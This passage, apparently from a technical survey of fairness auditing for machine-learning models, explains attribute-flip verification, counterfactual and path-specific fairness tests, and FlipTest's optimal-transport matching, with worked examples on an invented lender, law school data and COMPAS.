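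PyFair was more useful for checking repairs. Developers often repair a model by retraining it on the discriminatory pairs a generator has found, after giving both members of each pair the same label. Three versions of this retraining cut the flip rate of a census network from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61% in random samples. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each retrained network.

### Measuring the largest difference

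*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a different encoding in its tool, HyFair. HyFair also encodes two copies of the network, but it looks for the pair of inputs whose scores are furthest apart. The method needs linear equations, and ReLU neurons aren't linear, so HyFair writes each neuron's total as a − b, where neither a nor b is negative, and adds a switch, either 0 or 1, that forces a or b to be zero. The neuron's output is then a. For example, a total of 3 gives a = 3 and b = 0, and a total of −3 gives a = 0 and b = 3. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

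Akash and colleagues compared HyFair with Fairify on 20 of the census and bank marketing networks, which had 10 to 318 neurons, with a solver time limit of 100 seconds. HyFair found more discriminatory pairs in 17 of them. In the first census network, HyFair found an average of 23.2 pairs per run and took half a second to find the first one, while Fairify found an average of 1.4 and took 81.5 seconds. Fairify spends much of its time dividing the domain and pruning before it searches for pairs. Its solver also tends to return pairs that are close together.

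HyFair passes a network if no pair of scores differs by more than 0.05, so a network can pass and still have flips. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different decisions but pass the test. Scores of 0.70 and 0.80 fail it, although both applicants are approved. Akash and colleagues describe two bank marketing networks as certified fair, but in their own comparison Fairify found flips in both, as did Huang and colleagues. The tolerance may explain the conflict, or the solver may have run out of time. A lender could not rely on such a certificate to show that no decision would flip.

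A single pair can also understate how much the protected attributes matter. HyFair takes one applicant, tries every combination of race, sex and age, and sorts the scores into bands 0.05 wide. The network is k-discriminant for that applicant if the scores fall into k different bands. For example, scores of 0.12, 0.13, 0.48 and 0.81 fall into three bands, so k = 3. The highest possible k is 20.

Proving that k never exceeds some limit would require k + 1 copies of the network, so HyFair only searches for high values, starting from pairs that the solver has found. In four-hour runs, it reached k = 20 in six of the 12 census networks. In those six, changing only race, sex and age could move the score from one end of the scale to the other for some combination of job, education and other inputs. Such extremes are rare; in one network, about four of the 2,245 discriminatory inputs found in an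 average run reached that network's maximum of 19. Retraining often reduced the number of discriminatory inputs but made the worst case worse, so a developer who tracks only the count could miss this.

### Training without flips

Zhang and Sun try to make verification after training unnecessary. They start with a network whose weights are random but close to zero. This network is inaccurate, but Fairify can prove that it has no discriminatory pairs. For networks with 124 neurons in five hidden layers, the proofs took between 2 and 38 minutes on six datasets. Fairify ran for 178 minutes on an already trained census network and got through only 21 of its 16,000 regions.

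Training then has to improve the network without making it depend on the protected attribute. For each training example, the algorithm keeps the true value of the attribute with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + m − 1),

where m is the number of possible values, and otherwise substitutes another value at random. With two values and γ = 0, this is a coin toss, and the attribute carries no information. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out on average.

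Changing the protected attribute in the test records changed none of the trained networks' decisions. The networks were about 0.7 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks, but nearly 5 points less accurate on COMPAS data. The method added about 2% to training time on census data. The researchers also used it to train a network with 8.4 million parameters.

Zhang and Sun call the trained networks provably fair, but their central theorem shows only that an update is "expected" to preserve fairness. Updates that cancel out on average may not cancel out exactly in a given training run, and Fairify checked the networks only before training. The test results are good evidence of a low flip rate, but they don't prove that there are no flips. None occurred among 6,512 census records, which gives a statistical upper bound of about 0.05% on the flip rate for similar people.

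An engineer who wants a network without flips has a simpler option, which is to leave the protected attribute out.

### When group is not an input

The invented lender's model already leaves out group, so the auditor has nothing to flip. Adding a group column to the test file doesn't help, because the model never reads it. The lender passes however many pairs the auditor tests, and a verifier would certify it immediately, even though it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It would pass even if its managers had chosen postcode as an input in order to keep group B out, which would be disparate treatment.

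Galhotra and colleagues recognised this problem and gave two examples. Loan software can ignore age but still favour older applicants, who have higher incomes and larger savings. The software that Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery did not use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service. Galhotra and colleagues recommend also measuring such disparities on a realistic population, which again requires comparing groups.

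Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness Invariants* how much an attribute flip can miss. Their example is a small hiring program that takes an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone else whose experience minus college rank is above −5. Ethnicity is not an input, so the ordinary flip test finds nothing. But in the simulated population, members of one ethnic group attend colleges ranked 5 places worse than they otherwise would.

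An applicant has 12 years of experience and attended a college ranked 16. Her years of experience minus her college's rank is −4, and the program hires her. If she had belonged to the disadvantaged group, her college would have ranked 21, the difference would have been −9, and the program would have rejected her. Carrying a change of ethnicity through to college rank requires a causal model. When the researchers did this, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants (7.5%).

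### People who could not exist

A generator that chooses each feature's value independently can produce a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A flip here shows that the model depends on the protected attribute, but it may never affect a real person. The training data also contain nobody like this, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary. Changing the protected attribute can make even a real record impossible. The Adult data, for example, include a relationship column, so changing only the sex of a man listed as "husband" produces a female husband.

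Most possible inputs are far from anything in the data. Adult has 45,222 usable records and 4.8 billion possible inputs, about one record per 106,000 inputs. In the largest dataset that Du and Chen used, the ratio is one to about 14.5 billion. We can't tell from these ratios how many of the inputs are impossible, since any dataset leaves out many plausible people. There is little direct evidence of how many are. Du and Chen's measures, for example, cover the number of discriminatory inputs and the gaps between groups, but not how many of the generated people could exist.

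The tools exclude some impossible inputs. Fairify takes the range of each input from the training data. PyFair needs constraints that stop a person from having two marital statuses at once. These rules apply to one attribute at a time, so they allow the experienced 19-year-old. CausalFT goes further and requires one member of every pair to be a real record from the test data. The other member can still describe a female husband, because Du and Chen place no constraints on how the protected attribute combines with others. They argue that such constraints can themselves be discriminatory, and give the example of a talented student who graduates from university very young.

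Flips also occur in the records of real people. Zhang and Sun changed only the protected attribute in real test records and ran them through ordinary networks. Changing sex altered 3.6% of predictions on census data, 36% on health insurance data and 74% on data about law students. The census figure is far below the 22% to 33% flip rate that the generators produced for sex on the same dataset. The networks were different, but most of the gap probably arises because the generators search where flips are common.

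In their 2026 paper, Akash and colleagues change "husband" to "wife" whenever they change the person's sex, so that the altered record doesn't describe a female husband. Few people would object to that change, but it is harder to decide whether the person's occupation, working hours and income should change too, because that depends on how sex affects each of them.

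## Asking a causal model: tests of counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a criterion that carries a change in the protected attribute through to whatever it affects, such as a person's occupation and income. Counterfactual fairness requires that the person's output would still have been the same. Let D(a) be the decision a person would get if their attribute were a. For someone whose inputs are x and whose attribute is a, the condition is

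P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(b) = d | X = x, A = a)

for every decision d and every other value b. Both sides describe the same person, whose attribute is really a. A comparison of groups would put A = b on the right side and so bring in different people.

### Computing a counterfactual

The auditor needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors. A causal graph shows the same relationships as arrows from causes to effects. The descendants of the protected attribute are the variables that can be reached by following arrows from it, and only these can change when the attribute does.

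Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate the calculation with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income. Income runs from 0 to 1 and depends on nationality N, which is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and on a background factor U:

income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U.

Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The auditor works out his counterfactual in three steps.

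1. Infer the background factor. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, Bob's U is 0.2.
2. Change the attribute, setting N to 0.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. Bob's income as an immigrant would be 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The auditor then gives the fraud model an income of 0.7 and checks whether its prediction changes, which requires only query access to that model. Often several values of the background factor fit what the auditor knows about a person. The calculation then gives a range of counterfactuals, each with a probability, which is why the definition compares probabilities.

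This test can give the opposite result from an attribute flip. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and U is aggressiveness, which alone determines accidents. An insurer that sets premiums by X charges the group more for no good reason, while one that uses X − A charges for aggressiveness alone.

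A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 pays the first insurer 3 and the second insurer 2. Flipping A alone raises the second insurer's premium to 3, so that insurer fails the attribute-flip test. The first insurer passes because it never uses A. The counterfactual test also updates X to reflect the change in A, which lowers X to 2. The second insurer's premium then stays at 2, so it passes, but the first insurer's premium falls from 3 to 2, so it fails.

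### The law school model

Kusner and colleagues applied the test to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A school wants to predict first-year grades from undergraduate grades (GPA) and scores on the admission test (LSAT). They assumed that an unobserved quantity K, which they called knowledge, produces all three results together with race R and sex S:

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)

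LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))

first-year grade ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from", and the Poisson is a standard distribution for counts. After estimating the coefficients, the software infers which values of K are plausible for each student. If one group scores lower than another for the same knowledge in the fitted model, a student from that group gets a higher K than a student from the other group with the same score. To find out how a student would have done as a member of another group, the auditor keeps K, changes R and generates a new GPA and LSAT score.

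A second version of the model has no knowledge variable. It treats each result as the sum of the effects of race and sex plus an error specific to the student. Suppose the model predicts a GPA of 3.1 for women of one race and 3.3 for women of another. A woman of the first race with a GPA of 3.4 has an error of 0.3, so her counterfactual GPA as a member of the second race is 3.6. This version counts the whole average difference between races as an effect of race.

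The audit covered two ordinary models, one that received race and sex and one that did not. Under the assumption that the knowledge model was true, changing the students' race shifted both models' predictions, though it shifted the second model's less. Changing sex made little difference because sex had little effect on GPA or LSAT scores in the fitted equations. FlipTest, a matching method, later replicated this audit. Kusner and colleagues also trained two predictors that satisfy the criterion, one using only the inferred knowledge and the other using only the students' error terms.

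| Predictor of first-year grades | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| GPA and LSAT only | 0.894 |
| Students' errors only | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.929 |

Requiring counterfactual fairness therefore raised the error by 5% to 6% compared with the model that used everything. The last two predictors are fair if the equations are right, which the experiment did not test. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't refute such equations, even data from experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations imply the same distribution.

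The name of a hidden factor is also a guess. A second analysis covered 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. The researchers used race and a factor labelled "criminality" to explain who was searched, frisked or arrested, but they did not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model. The factor stands for whatever the police responded to apart from race, which could include a man's clothes or the street he was on.

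Some methods don't need the causal model's equations. A predictor that uses only variables the protected attribute does not influence is always counterfactually fair, so the auditor only needs to know which variables those are. The proof system in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) relies on this. To test how a married applicant would have fared if divorced, it removes the inputs that marital status influences, such as income and work experience, and runs the classifier on the rest. This works only if the classifier can handle incomplete records. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that neutralises the proxies in a job application and checks whether the decision changes, which requires only query access. But someone has to decide which inputs are proxies, and the method does not estimate what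 the applicant's record would have been if the protected attribute were different.

### What the lender's data leave open

The invented lender approves everyone in the north, where 60 of the 100 applicants in group A live and 40 of the 100 in group B. Suppose that group influences where people live, perhaps because northern landlords turn members of B away. Suppose also that there is no confounding, meaning that no other factor influences both group and postcode. Then if the applicants in B had belonged to A, 60 of them would have lived in the north, the same number as in A.

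The data do not show which 60. Each applicant in B belongs to one of four types, depending on where they would live if they were a member of each group.

| Home as a member of A | Home as a member of B | Number of the 100 applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| North | North | n |
| North | South | h |
| South | North | g |
| South | South | s |

The h applicants in the second row are those whom the lender refused but would have approved as members of A. Three equations constrain the numbers:

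n + h = 60, n + g = 40, n + h + g + s = 100.

They give h = 60 − n, g = 40 − n and s = n. Since g cannot be negative, n lies between 0 and 40, so h lies between 20 and 60.

Both extremes fit the data exactly. Give each applicant a background number U, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and let members of A live in the north if U is at most 60. If members of B live in the north when U is at most 40, then h = 20. If they instead live there only when U is above 60, then h = 60, and every applicant in B would have lived in the other area as a member of A. Either rule puts 40 members of B in the north. Statisticians call a quantity like h "not identified", because even unlimited data would not determine it.

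A further assumption can narrow the range. If belonging to B never helps anyone to live in the north, then g = 0 and h is exactly 20. Knowing the applicants' incomes does not narrow the range, because the split between north and south is the same at both income levels.

The lender fails the test anywhere in this range, because at least a third of its 60 refused applicants in B, and possibly all of them, would have been approved as members of A. But this verdict depends on there being no confounding. If group and postcode both result from where a person's grandparents settled, and neither influences the other, then changing someone's group would not change their postcode. The same 200 records would then give h = 0, and the lender would pass. If the auditor knows nothing about confounding, h can be anything from 0 to 60.

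### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Causal researchers divide a gap between groups into parts according to how it arises. The *standard fairness model*, which Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, use for this purpose, sorts the other variables into mediators, which the protected attribute may influence, and confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it. Let D(b, W(a)) be the decision for a person with attribute b whose mediators W have the values they would have had under a. The effects of changing a to b are then

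direct effect = P(D(b, W(a)) = 1 | A = a) − P(D(a) = 1 | A = a)

indirect effect = P(D(a, W(b)) = 1 | A = a) − P(D(a) = 1 | A = a)

spurious effect = P(D(a) = 1 | A = b) − P(D(a) = 1 | A = a).

The direct effect comes from changing the attribute while holding the mediators fixed, and the indirect effect comes from changing the mediators while holding the attribute fixed. The spurious effect is the gap that would remain if everyone had attribute value a. *Fair Enough?* (2023) places spurious effects causally before the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim associate direct effects with disparate treatment and indirect effects with disparate impact.

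The lender's direct effect is zero because its model does not use group as an input. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in B would have lived in the north if they had been members of A. Changing the group of all 100 applicants from B to A would then raise approvals from 40 to 50, an indirect effect of 10 points. The remaining 10 points of the gap, between 50 and the 60 approved in A, are spurious.

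The split depends on whether postcode is a mediator or a confounder, and researchers disagree about which it is. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip codes among their examples of confounders. *A review of causality-based fairness machine learning* draws an arrow from race to zip code in its example loan model and treats the path as potential discrimination. If postcode is a confounder, the lender's whole gap is spurious and the lender is counterfactually fair. If it is a mediator, the gap is indirect and the lender fails.

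An auditor who thinks some effects of a protected attribute are legitimate can test for path-specific fairness, which forbids only effects that travel along certain paths in the graph. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) defined both kinds of discrimination as path-specific effects. In the version by Kusner and colleagues, the auditor changes the attribute, carries the change along the unfair paths and holds everything else at its actual value. For Berkeley's graduate admissions, an auditor who regards the choice of department as the applicant's own would change her sex but keep her department, while one who thinks women were steered towards crowded departments would change the department too.

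If the lender persuades its auditor that postcode is a legitimate reason, the test has no downstream effects left to include. It only flips the protected attribute, and the lender passes. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) notes that path-specific fairness lets institutions decide which paths are admissible, so a firm that writes its own list of paths can heavily influence its own audit.

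Plečko and Bareinboim limit this freedom. If business necessity justifies a path, the attribute's effect on the prediction along that path must still equal its effect on the real outcome. Suppose group influences postcode without confounding, and 70% of northerners and 60% of southerners would repay. The share of applicants living in the north is 20 points higher in A than in B, so postcode accounts for a 2-point gap in repayment between the groups. But it accounts for a 20-point gap in the lender's approvals, so the lender would fail even if postcode were a legitimate consideration. To run this test, the auditor would need repayment data from the south, where the lender has never lent.

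Removing an effect can also make predictions less accurate. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) measured this for salary predictions based on 2018 American census data. Removing the indirect effect of sex, which runs through family status, education and work, increased the error most. Removing the direct effect closed more of the gap between men and women for each unit of added error.

### COMPAS and its graph

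Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated these effects for COMPAS scores. Their method extends the lender calculation to cases with too many types of people to list by hand. They proved that when variables have a limited number of values, hidden factors with a limited number of values can reproduce any causal model that matches the graph and the data. For race in the COMPAS data, 17 values are enough. Their algorithm draws 4,000 models compatible with the records, computes the effect in each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Where the data cannot narrow an effect down, this range depends partly on how the algorithm draws its models, so it isn't a strict bound like the lender's 20 to 60.

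They produced the graph with a causal discovery algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical independence to work out which arrows are possible. They then excluded implausible arrows, such as one from prior offences to race, and allowed hidden common causes wherever the data did not rule them out. In the graph they adopted, no path of arrows leads from race to the score, and hidden common causes account for all of the association between the two.

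The table shows how much each effect contributes to the gap in high scores, meaning those above 5, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants minus others | 25 | 0 | 0 | 23 to 28 |
| Over 30 minus under 30 | −20 | −45 to −3 | −11 to −4 | −26 to 32 |
| Men minus women | 6 | 0 | −2 to 17 | −13 to 15 |

Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness for race. But their graph guarantees the two zeros in the first row, whatever the data on scores. The spurious effect must then equal the observed gap, so the 23 to 28 points are the familiar difference in scores with a margin of error. Rho and colleagues describe this figure as how much a person's chance of a high score would have risen had they been black, but in their graph changing a person's race would not change the score.

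A different graph would reverse the verdict. If heavier policing gives black defendants longer records, there is a path from race to the score, and COMPAS would fail unless some other effect cancelled it out. Rho and colleagues include such a path when they introduce the method, with the example of a judge who is harsher on black defendants, but their graph for the COMPAS data omits it. Their algorithm can average over several graphs, but they used only one for each attribute, and they warn that another discovery algorithm might produce a different graph.

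They still consider the spurious effect unfair, because a scoring algorithm may infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against black defendants. An auditor who agrees would also have to examine spurious effects, because counterfactual fairness ignores them by design.

The results for age look contradictory at first. The text of the paper reports a direct effect between −24 and 0 points, while its table gives 3 to 45. The text describes a change from under 30 to over 30, and the table describes the opposite change, so both mean that being older lowers the score. (The table above reverses the sign so that the effects add up to the gap.)

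Other results in the paper conflict with this. For defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, Rho and colleagues estimate that being over 30 would have *raised* the chance of a high score, by 3 to 37 points for those charged with a misdemeanour and 1 to 25 points for those charged with a felony. The direct effect averaged over all defendants is also mostly positive, at 0 to 10 points, and the effect through prior offences is 5 to 24 points, although the indirect effect in the table is negative. These measures cover different people and hold different things fixed, so their signs can differ, but the paper does not show that this explains the reversal. Fewer defendants over 30 got high scores, but the analysis does not reliably show how much of that is a direct effect of age, or even whether the direct effect raises or lowers the chance of a high score.

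### Hidden causes and alternative graphs

An auditor who is unsure of the causal model can check how wrong it would have to be to change the result. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for a law school model in which race influences GPA and both influence LSAT scores. The original model assumes that a student's error terms for GPA and LSAT are unrelated. A hidden factor that affects both GPA and LSAT scores, such as private tutoring, would make the error terms correlated.

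Kilbertus and colleagues first built a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the errors are unrelated. They then assumed a correlation of p between the errors, refitted the equations, and used them to generate each student's counterfactual grades and scores. They measured unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction, which would be zero if the original model were right. An auditor can raise p until the unfairness becomes unacceptable, then ask experts whether that much hidden confounding is plausible.

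On the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and climbed again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the jump near zero and that numerical instability caused the climb near 1. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of satisfaction, with race as the protected attribute.

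At every level of confounding, the fair predictor's reported unfairness was lower than that of two ordinary predictors, one of which did not use race. But the comparison favors the fair predictor, because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions were from the fair predictor's, not by how much they changed when race changed. A predictor that was simply more accurate would also score badly on this measure. The experiments also left out hidden causes of race, which are the only links between race and the score in Rho and colleagues' graph.

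Valério and colleagues vary the graph instead. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, too many to try. Their method resamples the data, usually 100 times, runs a discovery algorithm on each resample, and collects every graph that fits the result. The auditor can impose rules, such as forbidding arrows into race. The method then fits equations to each graph, computes everyone's counterfactual, and reports how often the audited model's decision changes, with an interval for how that rate varies across the graphs.

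A test on synthetic data measured how many of a logistic regression's negative decisions became positive when the protected attribute changed. The model had two inputs, X₁ and X₂.

| Rule imposed on the graphs | Average share that switched | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0% to 60% |
| The attribute comes before X₁ and X₂ | 58% | 50% to 67% |
| The attribute does not influence X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 7% |

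The last two intervals do not overlap, although they describe the same model and come from the same data. An auditor who wrongly imposed the third rule would clear the model with great confidence. Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) warn in *FairPFN* that an incorrect graph can make an unfair model look fair. Their system, trained on about 1.5 million synthetic causal models, removes the effects of a protected attribute without requiring a graph from the user. But nothing causes the protected attribute in any of those models, so the system still relies on an assumption about the graph.

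The rules also mattered on the Adult census data. With no rules, the discovery algorithm could make sex an effect of occupation, and the audit found no clear discrimination. When Valério and colleagues put sex, age, race and native country before all other variables in the causal order, the audit found with high confidence that the models were unfair to women.

Three classifiers trained on COMPAS predicted reoffending without using race. Imposing no rules gave 1,061 causal graphs. Requiring race, age and sex to come before criminal history, with no arrows between race, age and sex, left 352. Across these 352 graphs, changing defendants' race from white to black switched between 27% and 42% of "will not reoffend" predictions to "will reoffend", depending on the classifier. For one classifier, the average and both ends of the interval were 28.8%.

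That interval covers only disagreement among the 352 graphs, all of which assume no hidden common causes, so Rho and colleagues' graph is not among them. Under that graph, race influences none of the classifiers' inputs, and the share of predictions that switched would be zero.

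## Matching people across groups: FlipTest

An auditor who can't defend any particular causal graph can still compare each person with a realistic member of the other group. To audit a hiring model for sex discrimination, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, pair each woman with a similar man, run both through the model and examine the pairs that get different decisions. The test requires only query access to the model and a sample that records each person's group.

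Black and colleagues argue that auditors rarely have a causal model, and that a wrong one leads to misleading conclusions. They add that disparate-impact law doesn't require the protected attribute to have caused the outcome, so a causal test may miss legally actionable discrimination.

An attribute flip doesn't need a causal model either, but it can produce very unusual people. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the heights and weights of 260 women and 247 men. Flipping the sex of a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg gives a woman of the same height and weight. The paper's matching method instead gives him a female counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. She is tall for a woman, as he is for a man.

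### Choosing the counterparts

If a model hires a man with 20 years of experience over a woman with none, the difference in treatment is weak evidence of discrimination. The auditor therefore wants counterparts to be as similar as possible, and needs a cost function c that says how different two people are. For two groups of n people each, an optimal transport mapping is the one-to-one matching f that minimises the average cost,

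(1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

Black and colleagues measure the distance between two people by adding up the absolute differences between their features and squaring the total. With a single feature, such as income, the mapping matches people by rank, so a woman at the 30th percentile of women is matched with a man at the 30th percentile of men. If the groups differ in size, the mapping can split one person among several counterparts.

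For the invented lender, suppose that a difference in postcode and a difference in income each count as 1. Of the 100 applicants in group B, 80 have a match in group A with the same income and postcode. That leaves 20 southerners in B and 20 northerners in A, each with 10 high and 10 low incomes. Matching them by income gives the smallest total difference, because each pair then differs only in postcode. The lender refused these 20 applicants in B and approved their counterparts. It did not approve anyone in B whose counterpart it refused.

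The earlier causal analysis, assuming no confounding, could only narrow the number of refused applicants in B who would have been approved as members of A to between 20 and 60. Optimal transport gives 20 because it moves as few people as possible. This amounts to assuming that belonging to B never helps anyone to live in the north. The choice of those 20 people is also partly arbitrary. The mapping gives northern counterparts to 10 of the 30 high-income southerners in B, but all 30 have identical records, so an auditor has no grounds for telling those 10 that they have a stronger complaint than the rest.

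### Approximating the map

Standard algorithms can find the exact mapping, but they are slow for large samples, and the result gives no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator G takes a woman's record and produces a man's. The discriminator D tries to give generated records higher scores than real ones. The generator learns to minimise

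(1/n) Σᵢ D(G(xᵢ)) + (λ/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, G(xᵢ)).

The first term is small when the generated men look real, and the second is small when each man resembles the woman he was generated from. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the generated men matched the real sample exactly, the first term would be the same for every generator that achieved this, so minimising the whole expression would mean minimising the average cost. The generator would then be an exact optimal transport mapping.

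Black and colleagues also prefer the approximation because it is more stable. They mapped a normal distribution to itself, using 500 points in each of 100 random draws, so each point's ideal counterpart was the point itself. The exact mapping pulled an off-centre point towards the average, and this effect grew with the number of features. A central point's counterpart also varied much more between draws under the exact mapping than under the neural network approximation. An exact mapping has to give everyone a counterpart from the sample, so each counterpart depends heavily on who else is in the sample.

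The disadvantage is that the network's counterparts are not real people, and they only roughly follow the other group's distribution. In a test on Chicago arrest data, the generated white people closely resembled the real ones in their number of violent arrests, but the two cumulative distributions for the trend in recent criminal activity differed by as much as 14 percentage points.

### Flipsets and demographic parity

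The flipset is everyone who receives a different decision from their counterpart. If 1 is the favourable decision, the positive flipset F⁺ contains the people the model approved but whose counterparts it refused, and the negative flipset F⁻ contains those it refused but whose counterparts it approved.

With an exact one-to-one mapping, the two flipsets are the same size if and only if the model satisfies demographic parity on the sample. To prove this for n women and n men, let b be the number of pairs in which the model approves both people.

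1. Every approved woman has a counterpart who is either approved or refused, so the number of approved women is b + |F⁺|.
2. Every man is the counterpart of exactly one woman, so the number of approved men is b + |F⁻|.
3. Subtracting, the number of approved women minus the number of approved men is |F⁺| − |F⁻|.

The difference is zero exactly when the model approves equal numbers of women and men. For the lender, 40 − 60 = 0 − 20.

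The proof doesn't use the cost function, so it holds even if the auditor pairs people at random. The difference in size between the flipsets is therefore the same as the gap in approvals. FlipTest also shows how large each flipset is and who is in it, which can reveal unfair decisions that cancel out in the approval rates. An auditor who matches only people with the same true outcome can use the same argument for equal opportunity or equalized odds.

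Black and colleagues look for a cause by producing a transparency report for each flipset. For every feature, the report gives the average difference between members and their counterparts, and the average sign of that difference, which is 1 if every member has a higher value and −1 if every member has a lower one. The lender's report would put postcode first and show no difference in income. A feature can also rank high because it correlates with one the model uses, so the auditor still has to check how the model works.

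### The experiments

Black and colleagues first measured how many flips the approximation produces by itself. They created two groups of 10,000 people with the same distribution of three features, and trained a complicated model to predict random labels from those features. A perfect map would have produced no flips. The approximation produced 167 in one direction and 148 in the other, about 3% of the people in each predicted class.

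The flipsets in the main experiments were mostly larger and more lopsided.

| Experiment | Worse decision than counterpart | Better decision than counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago risk scores, black people matched to white | 1,290 | 4 |
| Hiring, women matched to men | 715 | 1,215 |
| Law school grades, black applicants matched to white | 835 | 0 |
| Simulated arrests, group with more arrests matched to the other | 2,572 | 0 |

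The Chicago data came from a list the city used to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime, as victims or perpetrators. Black and colleagues deliberately built a biased classifier that relied only on age and narcotics arrests, which were correlated with race. It marked 3,683 black people as high-risk, and 1,290 of them had low-risk white counterparts. Only 4 of the 37,877 black people marked as low-risk had high-risk counterparts. The test detected the planted bias, since members of the larger flipset tended to be young and to have more narcotics arrests, and the transparency report ranked narcotics arrests first.

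The size of the disparity is less certain. The flipsets imply that the high-risk rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for black people than for white people. When Black and colleagues trained a second network to match white people to black people, the implied gap was 4.9 points. Exact mappings would give the same gap in both directions, so at least one network was noticeably inaccurate.

The hiring experiment used simulated data on work experience and hair length to test a model trained with a method meant to equalise hiring rates. The model hired 27% of men and 30% of women, which would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Yet it rejected 715 of the 10,000 women while hiring their male counterparts, and hired 1,215 while rejecting their counterparts. The net difference of 500 women is 5% of the sample, but hiring rates differed by only about 3 points, so some of these flips are again errors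 in the map.

The transparency reports show that the refused women had less experience than their counterparts, by 1.3 standard deviations on average. The hired women had longer hair than theirs, by 1.6 standard deviations, and slightly less experience. The model had learned to reward long hair in order to hire more women. Experience is usually a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate, so the 715 refused women may not have been treated unfairly relative to their counterparts. Black and colleagues conclude that the model may instead discriminate against some men.

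The FlipTest paper compares its transport network with Kusner and colleagues' causal model on the law school data, auditing a classifier that predicted whether a student would finish in the top half of the class. The causal model gave a negative flipset of 811 black applicants and the transport network gave one of 835, while both positive flipsets were empty. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier placed no black applicants in the top half. The positive flipsets therefore had to be empty, and the negative ones only counted the black applicants' counterparts whom the classifier placed in the top half. The transparency reports are more informative. Both ranked admission test scores above undergraduate grades, though the causal model gave larger differences for each.

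De Lara and colleagues explain why optimal transport and causal counterfactuals can agree. Suppose that belonging to B lowers everyone's test score by 5 points, and that nothing else links group and score. The causal counterfactual of a student in B with a score of 60 is a student with 65. Optimal transport makes the same match because adding 5 points to everyone's score preserves their ranks. They proved that the two methods coincide for this kind of model, and for some others, if there is no confounding and the transport cost is squared Euclidean distance. But if hidden common causes account for the whole association, as in the COMPAS graph that Rho and colleagues adopted, changing a person's race would not change the score. Optimal transport would still match people with different records, so FlipTest could report flips where a causal test would report none.

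### Similar records or similar ranks

A simulation by Black and colleagues shows how FlipTest differs from FairTest, which searches for subgroups defined by the model's inputs. They generated two groups of 10,000 people, one of which tended to have more prior arrests. Their model labeled people with no arrests low-risk and those with two or more high-risk, and assigned labels at random to people with exactly one.

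FairTest detected the association between group and risk in the whole sample, but the association was weaker in every subgroup it tested because people with similar numbers of arrests got similar decisions. FlipTest matched people with two to four arrests in one group to people with one arrest in the other. This produced 2,572 flips in one direction and none in the other. Everyone in the flipset had more arrests than their counterpart, by an average of 1.44.

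Neither result is wrong. If arrests are a good measure of risk, the auditor should compare people with the same number of arrests. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, someone in that group with three arrests may be comparable to someone in the other group with one. Black and colleagues recommend FairTest when the input features can justify differences in the model's output. The auditor must therefore judge how well arrests measure risk before choosing a test.

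### Nearest neighbours

A simpler audit compares each person with the most similar people in the other group, without requiring everyone to have a different counterpart. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a tool for checking models for bias, includes a metric of this kind. As described in AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, it is

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n,

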